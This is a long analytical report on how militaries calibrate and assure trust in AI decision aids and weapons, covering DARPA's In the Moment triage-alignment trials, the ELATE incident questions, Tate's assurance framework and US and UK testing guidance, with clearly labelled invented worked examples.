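Much of this work concerns weapons, whose operators may be supervising a machine that acts on its own rather than weighing its advice. Patriot can work either way, depending on its mode.

Most of the checks in the table also apply easily to decision-support systems. An analyst needs to know the limits of a targeting tool as much as a soldier needs to know those of an armed robot, and testers should try both with ordinary users.

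Feedback on errors is harder to get with decision-support software than with a robot. An operator can see a robot drive into a ditch, but an analyst whose software ranks ten buildings as likely command posts may never learn which rankings were wrong. Testers of decision-support systems therefore depend heavily on cases where they already know the answer.

Some military judgements cannot be tested against a known answer. One is the proportionality assessment, the judgement of whether the expected civilian harm from an attack would be excessive compared with the military advantage. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) applied a model of human-AI teaming to this assessment, with confidence scores as part of joint decisions, and judged the model effective. That result comes from modelling and simulation and does not settle what a score would mean to a commander. "80 per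 cent confident" has a clear meaning when it refers to whether a building is occupied, because someone can count how often such estimates prove correct, but nobody can do that for whether a number of deaths would be excessive.

### How to calibrate trust, step by step

The methods used in these programmes can be combined into a five-step procedure. The example is again the imaginary tool that identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time in open desert by day and 60% of the time in a town at dusk.

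The developers and testers first describe where the tool works well. They run it on images with known contents and record its accuracy for each kind of terrain, light and weather. They cannot test every condition, and the Department of Defense warns that current methods wrongly assume that a few test points will predict an AI system's performance elsewhere. A useful description therefore has to say which conditions, such as snow, are untested. It should also show how good the evidence is. Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model for Characterizing and Communicating Trustworthiness*, propose scoring the evidence on five dimensions, one of which is how well developers have measured and described the system's performance.

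Operators still have to work out which conditions apply to the image in front of them, so the second step is to have the tool report its own confidence. In 2019 DARPA, the defense department's agency for high-risk research, announced a programme called Competency-Aware Machine Learning, which sought systems that would continuously assess their own performance and warn their human partners when a change in weather or lighting affected it. SpaceWar's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) gives an example from Jiangying Zhou, the programme's manager, of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car can tell a person from an object with 90 per cent accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times, while the second is 99 per cent accurate but has done the task fewer than 100 times.

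The passenger needs both numbers. If the second car was right in 98 of 99 attempts, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for its true accuracy starts at about 94 per cent, so it is probably the better choice. But "fewer than 100" could mean ten attempts, and if all ten were correct, the interval would start at about 69 per cent.

Testers also have to check that the tool's confidence reports are accurate. Of the images that it marks as vehicles with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 in 100 should contain vehicles. If only 60 do, operators who rely on the display will learn to overtrust the tool, and they may be worse off than with no display. Such overconfidence is most likely in unfamiliar conditions, where operators most need the warning. DARPA's announcement set out what the agency hoped machines would do, so it is not evidence that they can. The agency's later In the Moment programme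 instead tried to make a machine decide as its user would.

In the third step, instructors show operators the tool's failures. They might present 50 images of towns at dusk, ask operators to predict which ones the tool will get wrong, and reveal the answers. Operators who improve at this are learning where the tool fails as well as how often. Instructors have to include rare, grave errors deliberately. They should also say how rare those errors are, or a lesson full of failures may leave operators with too little trust.

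Operators can cope more easily with failures that follow a pattern. One intelligence worker gained confidence in a poor algorithm because it "consistently gives results that are imperfect", which made its behaviour predictable. Operators can learn such patterns by rehearsing with a system before a mission. CSET reports that DARPA's Squad X experiments, which paired infantry squads with uncrewed vehicles, showed the value of including the AI when soldiers planned and rehearsed.

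The fourth step is to compare trust with performance. Suppose an operator estimates the tool's accuracy before and after training, with these invented results:

| Setting | Tool's accuracy | Operator's estimate before | Operator's estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert by day | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| Town at dusk | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Average | 77.5% | 77.5% | 78.5% |

The training has greatly improved the operator's estimates, which were off by 15 percentage points in each setting and are now off by an average of four. But average trust has risen by only one point, so anyone who looked only at that figure would conclude that the training had almost no effect.

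The Department of Defense calls trust properly calibrated when an operator's reliance on a system matches its performance. This definition is practical because testers can observe reliance, but they need to compare more than overall rates. An operator who follows 90 per cent of the advice from a system that is right 90 per cent of the time may still reject some correct advice and follow some wrong advice, so testers have to check which recommendations the operator rejected.

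Testers also have to find out why reliance changed. Benk and Sokol explain that researchers traditionally call trust appropriate when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and usually test this by making the system better or worse and measuring how much people rely on it. Testers could give half the operators a weaker version of the vehicle tool. If both groups relied on the tool equally, something other than its performance would be causing their trust, perhaps the maker's reputation.

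Not everyone thinks measuring trust deserves so much effort. In *Letting Go of the Numbers*, written at Carnegie Mellon, Carol Smith argues that trust is too complex, transient and personal to measure easily, but that researchers can measure a system's trustworthiness. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, tell testers to look beyond the technology and study how people develop trust. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) describes a shortage of well-developed methods for aligning people's expectations with an AI system's performance and for recognising when trust has reached the best level. It proposes tracking trust over time, which would at least show which events changed it.

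Finally, the developers or instructors change whatever caused the mismatch. If operators don't know that the tool is poor at dusk, they need training. If they know but can't tell when an image was taken, the interface should show the time. If neither change helps, the commander can forbid the tool's use in towns at dusk until the developers improve it. The programme must then repeat the comparison, and do so again after any update that changes how the tool behaves. Experimental results differ on how much training and interface changes improve operators' judgement, so a programme should not assume that its remedy worked.

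### ELATE: questions from 67 incidents

Tests reveal the mismatches developers thought to look for, and incidents in real use can reveal others. Stephen Dorton and Jeff Stanley of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, collected 67 cases of people gaining or losing trust in AI. They interviewed eight users, mostly in defence, intelligence and aviation, took 29 cases from earlier publications, and found 30 in a public database of AI incidents. For each case they asked what had changed people's trust, what had contributed to it, and what question might have led the developers to deal with it in time. *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)* (Dorton and Stanley, 2024) lists 53 items based on the answers.

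One junior military user nearly created an unwarranted emergency, not knowing that the software was designed to recommend the most dangerous threat it could not completely rule out. The matching question in ELATE is how users will learn about a system's biases and default settings. More trust would not have helped another group of users, who believed the output of a mapping tool but could not act on it because nobody had told them whether red meant "stay away" or "be alert".

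A third case shows how an upgrade can remove the information users need to judge how far to trust an AI. When developers added AI to a display, they took away the raw data. Users had relied on faint signals in that data to spot what the AI missed, and they protested until the developers put it back.

Dorton and Stanley suggest that developers and users discuss some of the questions for 30 to 60 minutes at the beginning or end of each development cycle. The group writes down how each problem might arise in its system and how members will know they have dealt with it. This would suit a project like Maven, with its 90-day cycles. Dorton and Stanley admit that a team can dismiss a question as irrelevant or answer it superficially, and that the list does not include ways to fix the problems.

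The choice of incidents also biases the list towards undertrust. From the database, Dorton and Stanley kept cases in which they could identify who had lost trust in which system. People who trusted a bad system and never found out would not appear in such a search. Dorton and Stanley made an exception for a driver who had expressed high trust in an autonomous vehicle and later died in it. One of the 53 items concerns how users might come to have too much or too little confidence, but a collection of cases in which people followed wrong advice would probably have produced more questions about overtrust.

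### What the programmes count as success

Critics can object that a programme may describe its aim as calibration but count only increases in trust as success. The programmes' documents give this objection some support.

Sablon's slides place CaTE under the heading "Pushing towards Warfighter Trust". The text below it is more balanced, with a promise of evidence for assurance and methods for calibrating trust. Carnegie Mellon University likewise describes CaTE's goal as measures of "calibrated levels of trust". But neither the slides nor the university's announcement mentions that soldiers trusting a system less might be a good result.

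Other programmes have more openly favoured increasing trust. CSET reports that DARPA ran simulated dogfights in which an AI system beat an experienced F-16 pilot, and that the programme's manager said the trials were "all about increasing trust in AI". The armaments challenge that Saliba presented treated over-reliance as a danger. Yet in SERC's *Research Highlight*, Saliba describes trust as the difference between "confidently relying" on a system and "cautiously questioning it". An operator with well-calibrated trust has to do both, depending on the system and the conditions.

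ELATE has a similar problem. Dorton and Stanley warn against too much trust as well as too little, but they also call trust "critical to adoption", and they wrote their questions to help developers prevent losses of trust and encourage gains. This is often harmless, because developers can prevent a loss of trust by fixing a fault. But one user in their study said a sleeker, better organised interface would raise their trust more than a better algorithm would. A developer who took that advice could raise trust without making the system's recommendations more accurate.

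The Department of Defense's testing guidance is least open to the objection, because testers who follow it must compare trust with performance and report overtrust as a fault. But the guidance is for test teams, and a programme manager who needs a system in service could still treat overtrust as a smaller problem than operators' reluctance to use the system.

If soldiers undertrust a good system, a successful programme will raise their trust, so rising trust is not in itself evidence of bad faith. Competency-Aware Machine Learning might have raised trust in this way by showing soldiers when a machine was reliable. To tell such a programme from one that merely promotes its product, outsiders would need separate figures for overtrust and undertrust. They would also need to know, before the trial began, what result would lead the programme to tell soldiers to use the system less.

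## DARPA's In the Moment: making a machine decide as its user would

Trust calibration works poorly for decisions that have no agreed right answer. Two experienced medics can agree about every casualty's wounds and still treat different people first, and the outcome won't prove either of them wrong. DARPA started its In the Moment programme for decisions like this. Its researchers measure a person's priorities, tune an algorithm to match them, and then test whether the person would delegate decisions to it.

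DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* gives the hypothesis that a person will be more willing to trust AI with difficult, high-stakes decisions if the algorithm can be aligned with that particular person. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (2024), Matt Turek, the programme's first manager, defines trust narrowly as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to an algorithm. He wanted to look for the basis of trust in human characteristics, such as tolerance for risk or respect for rules, whereas AI researchers often look for it in technical performance, such as a low error rate.

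Delegation goes further than decision support, because a medic who has delegated a decision can no longer reject the machine's choice. DARPA wanted delegation from the start. Proto (2022) reported that the agency was asking for a "human off the loop" tool, which would decide without anyone's approval. But the same tuning could shape the advice of a system that leaves the decision to a person.

### From two casualties to an alignment score

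DARPA divided the work among contractors. Raytheon BBN and Soar Technology would measure people's attributes, Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research would build the algorithms, and CACI would run the evaluation, according to DARPA (2023).

The researchers begin with cases on which experts disagree. Turek chose battlefield triage, the sorting of casualties by who gets treatment first, because it exposes such disagreements. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes 62 written triage scenarios, each with several defensible answers. Cognitive scientists wrote them so that each answer would clearly show a high or low level of some attribute. The six attributes include fairness, which means valuing people equally whatever their group or past actions, and "moral desert", the tendency to favour patients who have behaved well.

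Next, participants fill in psychological questionnaires and make choices in scenarios, and researchers use the answers to work out how strongly each attribute guides each person. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) record each attribute as a spread of scores, because a medic who usually tries to save the most lives will sometimes choose differently. They estimated that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 choices per person in each scenario. That was more than they could collect, so they used fewer and smoothed the results statistically.

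Engineers then tune the algorithm. Hu and colleagues did this by giving language models written instructions. To get a decision high in fairness, they asked the model five times with a description of a very fair decision-maker and five times with one of an unfair decision-maker. They counted answers from the first set in favour of an option and answers from the second against it. Before tuning, the best model, Llama 2 13B, picked the answer with the requested level of an attribute about half the time. Afterwards it did so 83 per cent of the time for high levels and 86 per cent for low ones. Another model, Falcon 7B, stayed near half. Both are small models from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to what current models could do.

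In the later method that Kitware describes in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the language model no longer picks an answer. It only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple formula then selects the option nearest to the person's own profile. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) explains that the ratings run from zero to one.

*ALIGN* (2025) describes software for comparing such algorithms. One of its cases involves a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. A model tuned to reward moral conduct gave priority to treating the person who had intervened, while the untuned model decided differently. In a version of this case invented for this report, the thief belongs to the medic's own unit, and two possible medics have invented scores. Medic A scores 0.8 for merit focus (favouring patients who are not to blame for what happened) and 0.3 for affiliation focus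 (favouring one's own unit). Medic B scores 0.4 and 0.8.

| Option | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance from medic A | Distance from medic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the thief first | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Treat the person who intervened first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.86 |

The distance is the length of the straight line between two points on a graph of the two attributes. An algorithm tuned to medic A would treat the person who intervened, and one tuned to medic B would treat the thief. Both patients are equally badly hurt in the example, so the severity of their injuries doesn't affect either result.

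An alignment score then expresses how closely the machine resembles the person across many cases. Cohn and colleagues use a statistic called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions P and Q with their average, M:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all, so a low divergence means high alignment. If a medic picks the option that saves more lives in 80 cases out of 100, a machine that picks it in 70 has a divergence of about 0.01 from the medic, and one that picks it in 20 has a divergence of about 0.28.

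A good score doesn't guarantee that the medic and the machine agree on any particular case. If each chooses to save more lives in 80 of 100 cases, the divergence is zero, but they still disagree on 40 cases if their 20 exceptions don't overlap.

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) describes the plan for the last step, the delegation test. Triage professionals would see records of decisions by an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm that had no information about anyone's attributes, and a human professional. Without knowing who had made which decisions, they would say which decision-maker they would delegate to.

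Hiding the decision-maker's identity keeps prejudice for or against machines out of the ratings. It also means the test can't show whether medics would delegate to a decision-maker they knew was a machine, which is what DARPA's hypothesis is about. Earlier research gives no clear answer. One study found that people prefer humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another found people more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person.

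### What the trials found

Cohn and colleagues first gave triage scenarios to ten people and found that their choices fell into recognisable clusters. They then rehearsed the main evaluation with 32 participants, including military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. The rehearsal tested two attributes, the priority a person gives to saving the most lives and the priority they give to survivors' quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

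The researchers thought they had asked too few questions, about 12 per attribute, and that the scenarios had left participants unsure how to apply their priorities. For the next trial they added a standard estimate of how badly each casualty was hurt. Alignment then predicted trust and delegation for the number of lives saved, but the results for quality of life were still weak or inconsistent. When they rescored the same trial by comparing each participant's answers with those of a larger reference group, they found the effect for both attributes.

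That last result needs to be confirmed in a new sample, because researchers who change the scoring after a disappointing result may settle on a method that happens to suit their data.

CACI's evaluation used different attributes and more people. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report results for 64 of the 75 participants they recruited from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Of the 75, 52 were combat medics. Besides merit and affiliation, the team measured how far medics put their own safety first and whether they would leave a patient to search for more casualties. Each participant judged an algorithm close to their own profile, one far from it and a baseline. The trials probably belong to the programme's second phase, since one of that phase's aims was to combine several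 attributes.

| What alignment predicted | Strength of the relationship | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating, one attribute | r = 0.22 | 189, from 63 people |
| Trust rating, several attributes | r = 0.23 | 256, from 64 people |
| Choice of the aligned algorithm over the baseline | odds ratio 2.75 | 256 |

These relationships are statistically significant but small. A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in trust ratings, even though the trial included algorithms chosen to be as unlike the participant as possible.

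Participants also chose the aligned algorithm over the baseline 85 per cent of the time, but they had to choose one of the two. Even a medic who would not have let either algorithm make decisions about a patient had to pick one, so the figure measures which algorithm medics preferred, not how many decisions they would delegate.

McVay and colleagues also put people through a triage exercise in virtual reality, where they could move and act freely. The earlier assessments of participants' attributes predicted the order in which they treated casualties and whom they evacuated, so the questions do seem to measure something that lasts beyond the questionnaire.

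British medics took a similar test in October 2025, at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an account by Dstl, the UK defence ministry's research laboratory, describes how scientists measured the medics' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Next, an AI played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not. The participants reviewed its decisions and said whether they trusted this medic enough to delegate, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Dstl gave no results when it described the trials in March 2026.

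### The second phase

In April 2025 the programme entered its second phase, which DARPA originally planned to last 18 months. Kitware describes the new focus as delegation with the human off the loop, though that had been the long-term aim since 2022. The work also moved into cyber defence, where the algorithm must weigh keeping information secret against keeping it accurate and systems running. If an intruder may have reached a server, for example, disconnecting it protects the data but cuts off everyone who needs the service.

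The argument for leaving people out is speed. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, a paper from the programme, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) see an urgent need for autonomous AI where people have only seconds to decide and human oversight would cause unacceptable delay. That may well describe some cyber attacks, but it describes triage less well, since a medic must still reach each patient and treat the wound, and deciding often takes only a small part of that time.

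Kitware gives two versions of the second phase's target. One is that preference for aligned decision-makers over baseline systems should rise from 60 to 85 per cent. The other, in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), is that the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI should rise by the same amount. CACI's test, in which participants chose between two algorithms, fits the first. Its figure of 85 per cent is not evidence for the second, which would be a far larger claim.

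### Is resemblance a good reason to delegate?

People choose a relative to make medical decisions for them if they become unconscious, and they want someone who would choose as they would. If the relatives agree on the facts and differ only in their values, an accuracy score would not help pick the right one. Military commanders have a similar problem. Turek argued that one fixed set of values for risk would not suit the defense department, because a commander's intent changes from one situation to the next.

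But according to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a rational person deciding whether to delegate considers how accurate the delegate's beliefs are and what actions it has available, as well as whether it shares their values. Trusting an agent with every problem would require near-perfect agreement on values and complete confidence in its knowledge. In the Moment's score covers only values, so a machine could match the medic's priorities exactly and still mistake a collapsed lung for panic.

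A person's priorities are also hard to separate from their mistakes, because researchers infer priorities from choices. Suppose a medic regularly misses internal bleeding in quiet patients and so treats noisy ones first. A researcher could record this as a preference for a certain kind of patient, and the tuned algorithm would then repeat the mistake as though it were a value. The injury estimates that Cohn and colleagues added reduce this danger in a trial because every participant sees the same facts, but medics in the field have to judge the injuries themselves.

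If a machine did learn its user's mistakes, the user would struggle to catch them. Suppose the medic and the machine each misjudge ten casualties in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both misjudge the same casualty only about once, and a medic who reviews the machine's decisions has a chance of catching its other nine errors. If the machine has learned the medic's mistakes, they misjudge the same ten people and the medic catches none of the errors.

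An experiment by Smith and colleagues suggests that users would trust a machine more if it decided as they would. The researchers showed 263 civilians triage decisions that either matched or opposed their own. A match multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. The participants had no medical training, so a machine's agreement with them was not evidence of its skill. The cases had no agreed right answer, so nobody can say the extra trust was misplaced. But there is little reason to think that agreement would stop increasing trust when the user and the machine were both wrong.

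DARPA's way of choosing attributes adds to the problem. It told applicants that it had no fixed list and wanted attributes that apply widely and predict trust. By that test, favouritism towards one's own unit would be a good attribute if medics trusted machines that shared it. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order in which the wounded are treated. The British trial avoided an open conflict with this rule by making the injuries comparable when it tested affiliation. A system in use would need the medical accuracy to recognise when injuries were no longer comparable.

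Dstl suggests that the research could let an experienced medic's principles guide other practitioners, so that they could triage more people more quickly. An inexperienced medic might be right to follow a machine that applied those principles because its choices would differ from their own. If people trust what resembles them, they may be most reluctant to delegate in the cases where it would help them most.

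### The programme's answer

The programme's researchers treat alignment as an addition to competence. McVay and colleagues describe the goal as "AI beyond competence", and DARPA defines a decision-making attribute as something other than skill and knowledge that shapes an expert's choice. On this account the machine must first be medically competent, and the user's priorities settle only the choices that medical knowledge leaves open. This division is sensible, but the delegation test does not check the machine's competence. Cohn and colleagues blur the distinction when they use the alignment score as a measure of trustworthiness, because a machine could get a perfect score by copying an incompetent medic exactly.

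In DARPA's original plan, Turek proposed to judge triage algorithms against the decisions of a range of trusted people. Researchers test algorithms that outline organs on scans in a similar way, because radiologists often disagree about where an organ's edge lies. This comparison could expose a decision that no expert would make, but not a mistake that most experts share. An algorithm tuned to one person lacks this check unless somebody adds it.

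Cohn and colleagues accept that personalisation could amplify a user's biases. Their example is a medic who values quality of life so highly that the machine neglects patients with severe disabilities. They propose keeping personalisation within limits set by medical doctrine and ethics. This would prevent the worst results, but the stricter the doctrine is, the fewer decisions depend on the user's priorities, and at some point it would be simpler to give every medic the same machine.

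DARPA also made legal and ethical advice one of the programme's four areas of work, with a role in developing future policy. Advisers from the University of Maryland and the Institute for Defense Analyses joined the researchers on a DARPA podcast, *When should machines decide?* (2024). The agency's introduction describes AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so", but measuring people's willingness to delegate does not show whether their trust is justified.

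Rebecca Crootof, a law professor and DARPA's first visiting scholar on the ethical, legal and societal effects of its research, has written about this work in a personal capacity. In *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, Crootof (2024) argues that designers should ask early on how people might misuse a technology, where its errors could come from and who will bear the risks. In triage, the casualties bear most of the risk, but in the trials, only the people who would delegate decisions are asked whom they trust.

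Crootof thinks such questions can prevent some harm but cannot replace redress. If an accident injures civilians and nobody has broken the law, neither international criminal law nor the rules on state responsibility give them a remedy. She proposes a way to compensate all civilians harmed in war. Compensation is needed even more when a machine decides alone, since there may be no medic whose judgement anyone can question.

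Sara Gerke, a law scholar whom Proto interviewed, asked whether the military would require medics who stay involved to follow the tool when they disagreed with it. She also wanted any triage model to be interpretable. Medics would then at least know what they were objecting to if, for example, the machine put a patient last because of a low score for merit.

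## The case for assurance: evidence about the system before trust in it

The trials in DARPA's In the Moment programme measured whether medics would hand decisions to a machine, but not whether the machine was medically competent. Supporters of assurance want testers to show first what a system does well, how often it fails and in what conditions. They want an authority to then decide, on that evidence, whether to permit its use. In their view, it makes sense to ask how far operators should trust the system only after these steps.

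Tate (2021) made this argument in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. He thinks that people who call for "trust" in military AI are often asking for several different things, and that using one word for all of them hides what each would require.

### Trustworthy, trusted and assured

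Tate calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

- When people use it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
- When people use it correctly, it dependably avoids doing things it should not.
- The people who work with it will dependably use it correctly.

Doing the job well and avoiding harm are separate conditions because a system can meet one without the other. The Patriot air defense system, for example, could intercept ballistic missiles but could also shoot down a friendly jet.

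The condition about people excludes systems that work well only with superhuman users. Tate's example is a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to act suddenly after hours of boredom. People are very bad at this, so the car is not trustworthy, even if its software works well the rest of the time. He also cites an earlier generation of software for reading medical images. It helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice it raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that physicians behave differently when they know they are in an experiment.

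A system can be trustworthy without anyone knowing that it is. Tate compares machine learning to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could bear. Drivers might have crossed such a bridge for years. In Tate's terms, they trusted it, and it may well have been trustworthy, but it was not assured. A system is assured when the responsible authorities have enough justified confidence in it to authorise its use in specified contexts. For a bridge, that could mean an engineer's calculations and a posted weight limit.

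How much confidence the authority needs depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Software that sorts requests for spare parts needs less supporting evidence than software that identifies targets.

### Why developers cannot build trust in

Tate rejects the common idea that developers can "build in" trust the way a watchmaker, working alone, builds accuracy into a watch. Trust depends on other people, and Tate says no known method lets designers produce the right amount of it in advance. They have to experiment with users to find out which procedures and information lead people to rely on the system appropriately.

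Different people also need different evidence. In 2020 Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz wrote that the ultimate goal of testing military AI should be to build trust, both with the commander who deploys a system and with the operator who decides whether to give it a task. Tate replies that commanders and operators have separate needs. The commander needs enough evidence to authorise the system, while the operator needs to know when to rely on it, which also depends on the interface, training and familiarity. Congress and the public also have their own needs.

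Evidence that persuades one audience may be useless to another. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it announced that the first flight would carry its president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. The announcement may have reassured passengers, but it gave regulators no information about the redesigned aircraft.

Tate makes a similar point about explanations, which many developers offer as a way to build trust. An explanation is useful if it helps operators rely on a system appropriately or gives an authority more confidence in a specific claim. An explanation that helps an operator in combat will probably not satisfy a regulator.

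### How assurance differs from calibration

| | Trust calibration | Assurance |
|---|---|---|
| **Whose belief is at issue** | The operator's | That of the authority that permits use |
| **What counts as evidence** | Comparisons of operators' trust and reliance with the system's performance | Test results and other findings, with an argument that links them to a claim about a stated use |
| **What counts as success** | Trust that rises and falls with performance | Enough justified confidence to permit the use, or good grounds for refusing it |
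| **Who can say no** | The operator, to one recommendation at a time | The authority, to a whole system or to some of its uses |

Operators' trust in a system can be well calibrated even when the system fails assurance. Suppose every analyst knows that a tool is right only 60 times in 100 in towns at dusk, and weighs its advice accordingly. Their trust is well calibrated, but a commander might still forbid the tool there because it wastes the analysts' time or because one tired analyst could approve a mistake. An assured system can also have badly calibrated users, for example if a new unit receives it without the training that the approving authority assumed.

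The two approaches overlap in Tate's condition that people will dependably use the system correctly. Even a tool that makes few errors does not meet this condition if operators approve those errors without noticing. The authority therefore needs the measurements of reliance that calibration researchers collect.

Calibration depends on assurance. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that operators' reliance can only be calibrated against a defined baseline of performance. No training can teach operators to match their trust to an unmeasured error rate. This is probably the best reason to put evidence about the system first.

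But developers need to consider operators while designing the system. Tate warns that the machine's side of the teamwork is built into its hardware and software, so later changes to training or the interface will not generally fix a bad design.

### An assurance case for a target-recognition aid

An assurance case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument that connects them. For example, the developers of the imaginary vehicle-recognition tool from earlier sections, which is good in open desert by day and poor in towns at dusk, might present one to a military command whose approval they want.

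They begin with a claim narrow enough to test: in open desert by day, trained analysts who use the aid will identify military vehicles at least as accurately as analysts without it, and will mistake civilian vehicles for military ones no more often. They then divide the claim into smaller ones and gather evidence for each. All the results below are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
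|---|---|---|
| The aid recognises military vehicles | It was right on 950 of 1,000 test images that its developers had never seen | The test camera was sharper than the cameras units have |
| It rarely labels a civilian vehicle as military | It made no such mistake with 300 civilian vehicles | The images included few pickup trucks, which both civilians and fighters drive |
| It warns analysts when conditions are unsuitable | It gave a warning on 290 of 300 images of towns, snow or dusk | An enemy could find a disguise that triggers no warning |
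| Analysts use it correctly | Forty ordinary analysts were at least as accurate with it as without it, and caught most of the errors that testers had planted | The analysts were unusually alert because they knew it was a test |

The last column lists what engineers call defeaters, reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. The developers have to answer each one or admit they can't. They could repeat the image test with the units' own cameras, and plant errors in routine exercises without telling analysts which day.

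The argument is the reason to expect the test results to hold in real use. For example, the images might cover the same kinds of desert, season and vehicle that the command expects to encounter. This part is easy to neglect because the claim and the evidence can both look sound without it. But if all 1,000 images came from one valley in one week, the results would be weak evidence of how well the system would work in the next valley.

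If the command accepts the assurance case, its permission should state the limits. Analysts may use this version of the aid in open desert by day, with the cameras that testers used. They may use it to find vehicles worth examining, but not as the only basis for a strike. The permission ends after six months, or sooner if the developers change the software. The command would refuse permission for towns at dusk, where the aid is wrong 40% of the time, even if operators there liked it.

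### Why experience cannot replace testing

A short calculation shows that many uses of a tool without trouble can prove little about it. Operators with that experience may still feel that they have all the evidence they need.

Suppose a tool is wrong with probability p each time somebody uses it. The chance that it gets through n uses without an error is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

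p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 30 uses without an error, the upper bound on the tool's error rate is about 9.5 per cent. After 300 uses it is about 1 per cent, and after 3,000 about 0.1 per cent. In the assurance case above, the aid made no errors with 300 civilian vehicles, which shows only that it probably mislabels fewer than one in 100. If analysts working alone mislabel one in 200, the testers need about 600 vehicles without an error to show that the aid probably does no worse.

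Patriot's record in 2003 was a small sample of this kind. Razin and Alexander report that it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged during the invasion of Iraq. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28 per cent. They are also evidence only of how Patriot performed against missiles, while the errors that killed three airmen involved friendly aircraft.

The Army's tests before the war were weak evidence about aircraft too. Razin and Alexander report that they included a few intercept tests, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flights. Coalition aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features the tests had lacked. Even if 300 simulated flights had closely resembled the real ones and produced no errors, they would not have ruled out an error rate of 1 per cent, which is 200 errors in 20,000 flights past a battery.

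The calculation holds only if conditions stay the same and somebody notices every error. A record from the desert does not apply in a town, and an update may make the old record irrelevant. A record may also look clean only because nobody has checked it.

Testers face the same arithmetic, but unlike operators, they can run 3,000 images through a tool in a day, check each result against a known answer, and deliberately choose hard cases. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns against only repeating tests under the same conditions, because this shows how much results vary under those conditions but not what happens under others.

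Some errors are too rare for tests to rule out. To show that a grave error happens less than once in 100,000 uses, testers would need about 300,000 uses without one. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, accepts that AI may bring safety risks that are difficult to quantify. It says nobody can yet prescribe how to resolve these risks without "architectural mitigation", which means designing the wider system to contain the AI's failures. For the target-recognition aid, the strike software could block any target that a second source has not confirmed.

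### What American guidance requires

The September 2025 guidebook recommends assurance cases and, like Tate, separates trust from trustworthiness. Testers should find out when a system performs well, when it performs badly and when its performance is uncertain. Questionnaires about how users feel are not enough to evaluate how people and machines work together.

However, the guidebook is not a directive, and it does not cover "human decision aids that do not physically act". It covers a robot that finds a target and drives towards it, but not software that shows the same target to an analyst, although its methods would mostly work for both. For testing AI itself, the Department of Defense refers readers to its February 2025 guidebook, which includes the checks on operators' trust described earlier.

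The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets binding procedures for operational testing, in which testers try a system in realistic conditions. Testers must keep a set of test data that the developers never see, so that nobody can tune the system to pass. They must also evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time. These requirements make Tate's condition about people part of an official test plan. The Pentagon's operational test office, which issued the manual, has since lost much of its staff.

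The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. The department plans to add them once its procedures for testing them mature. A language model that drafts courses of action for a commander therefore falls outside both the binding manual and the September guidebook, although many of its mistakes would be harder to spot than a mislabelled truck.

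### What the British directive requires

The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers AI throughout the British armed forces, including software that only gives advice. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for good practice.

| Subject | What the ministry asks for | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Show that the AI meets its targets, with confidence that matches the risk of failure | Must |
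| Range of tests | Cover the intended conditions and their edges, and show that the AI behaves safely outside them | Must |
| Updates | Test existing behaviour as well as new behaviour | Must |
| Monitoring | Keep checking performance and the surroundings during use | Must |
| Advice to operators | Identify other sources of information, to show how much influence the AI may have | Should |
| Risky decisions | Have a relevant expert make additional checks on the AI's output | Should |

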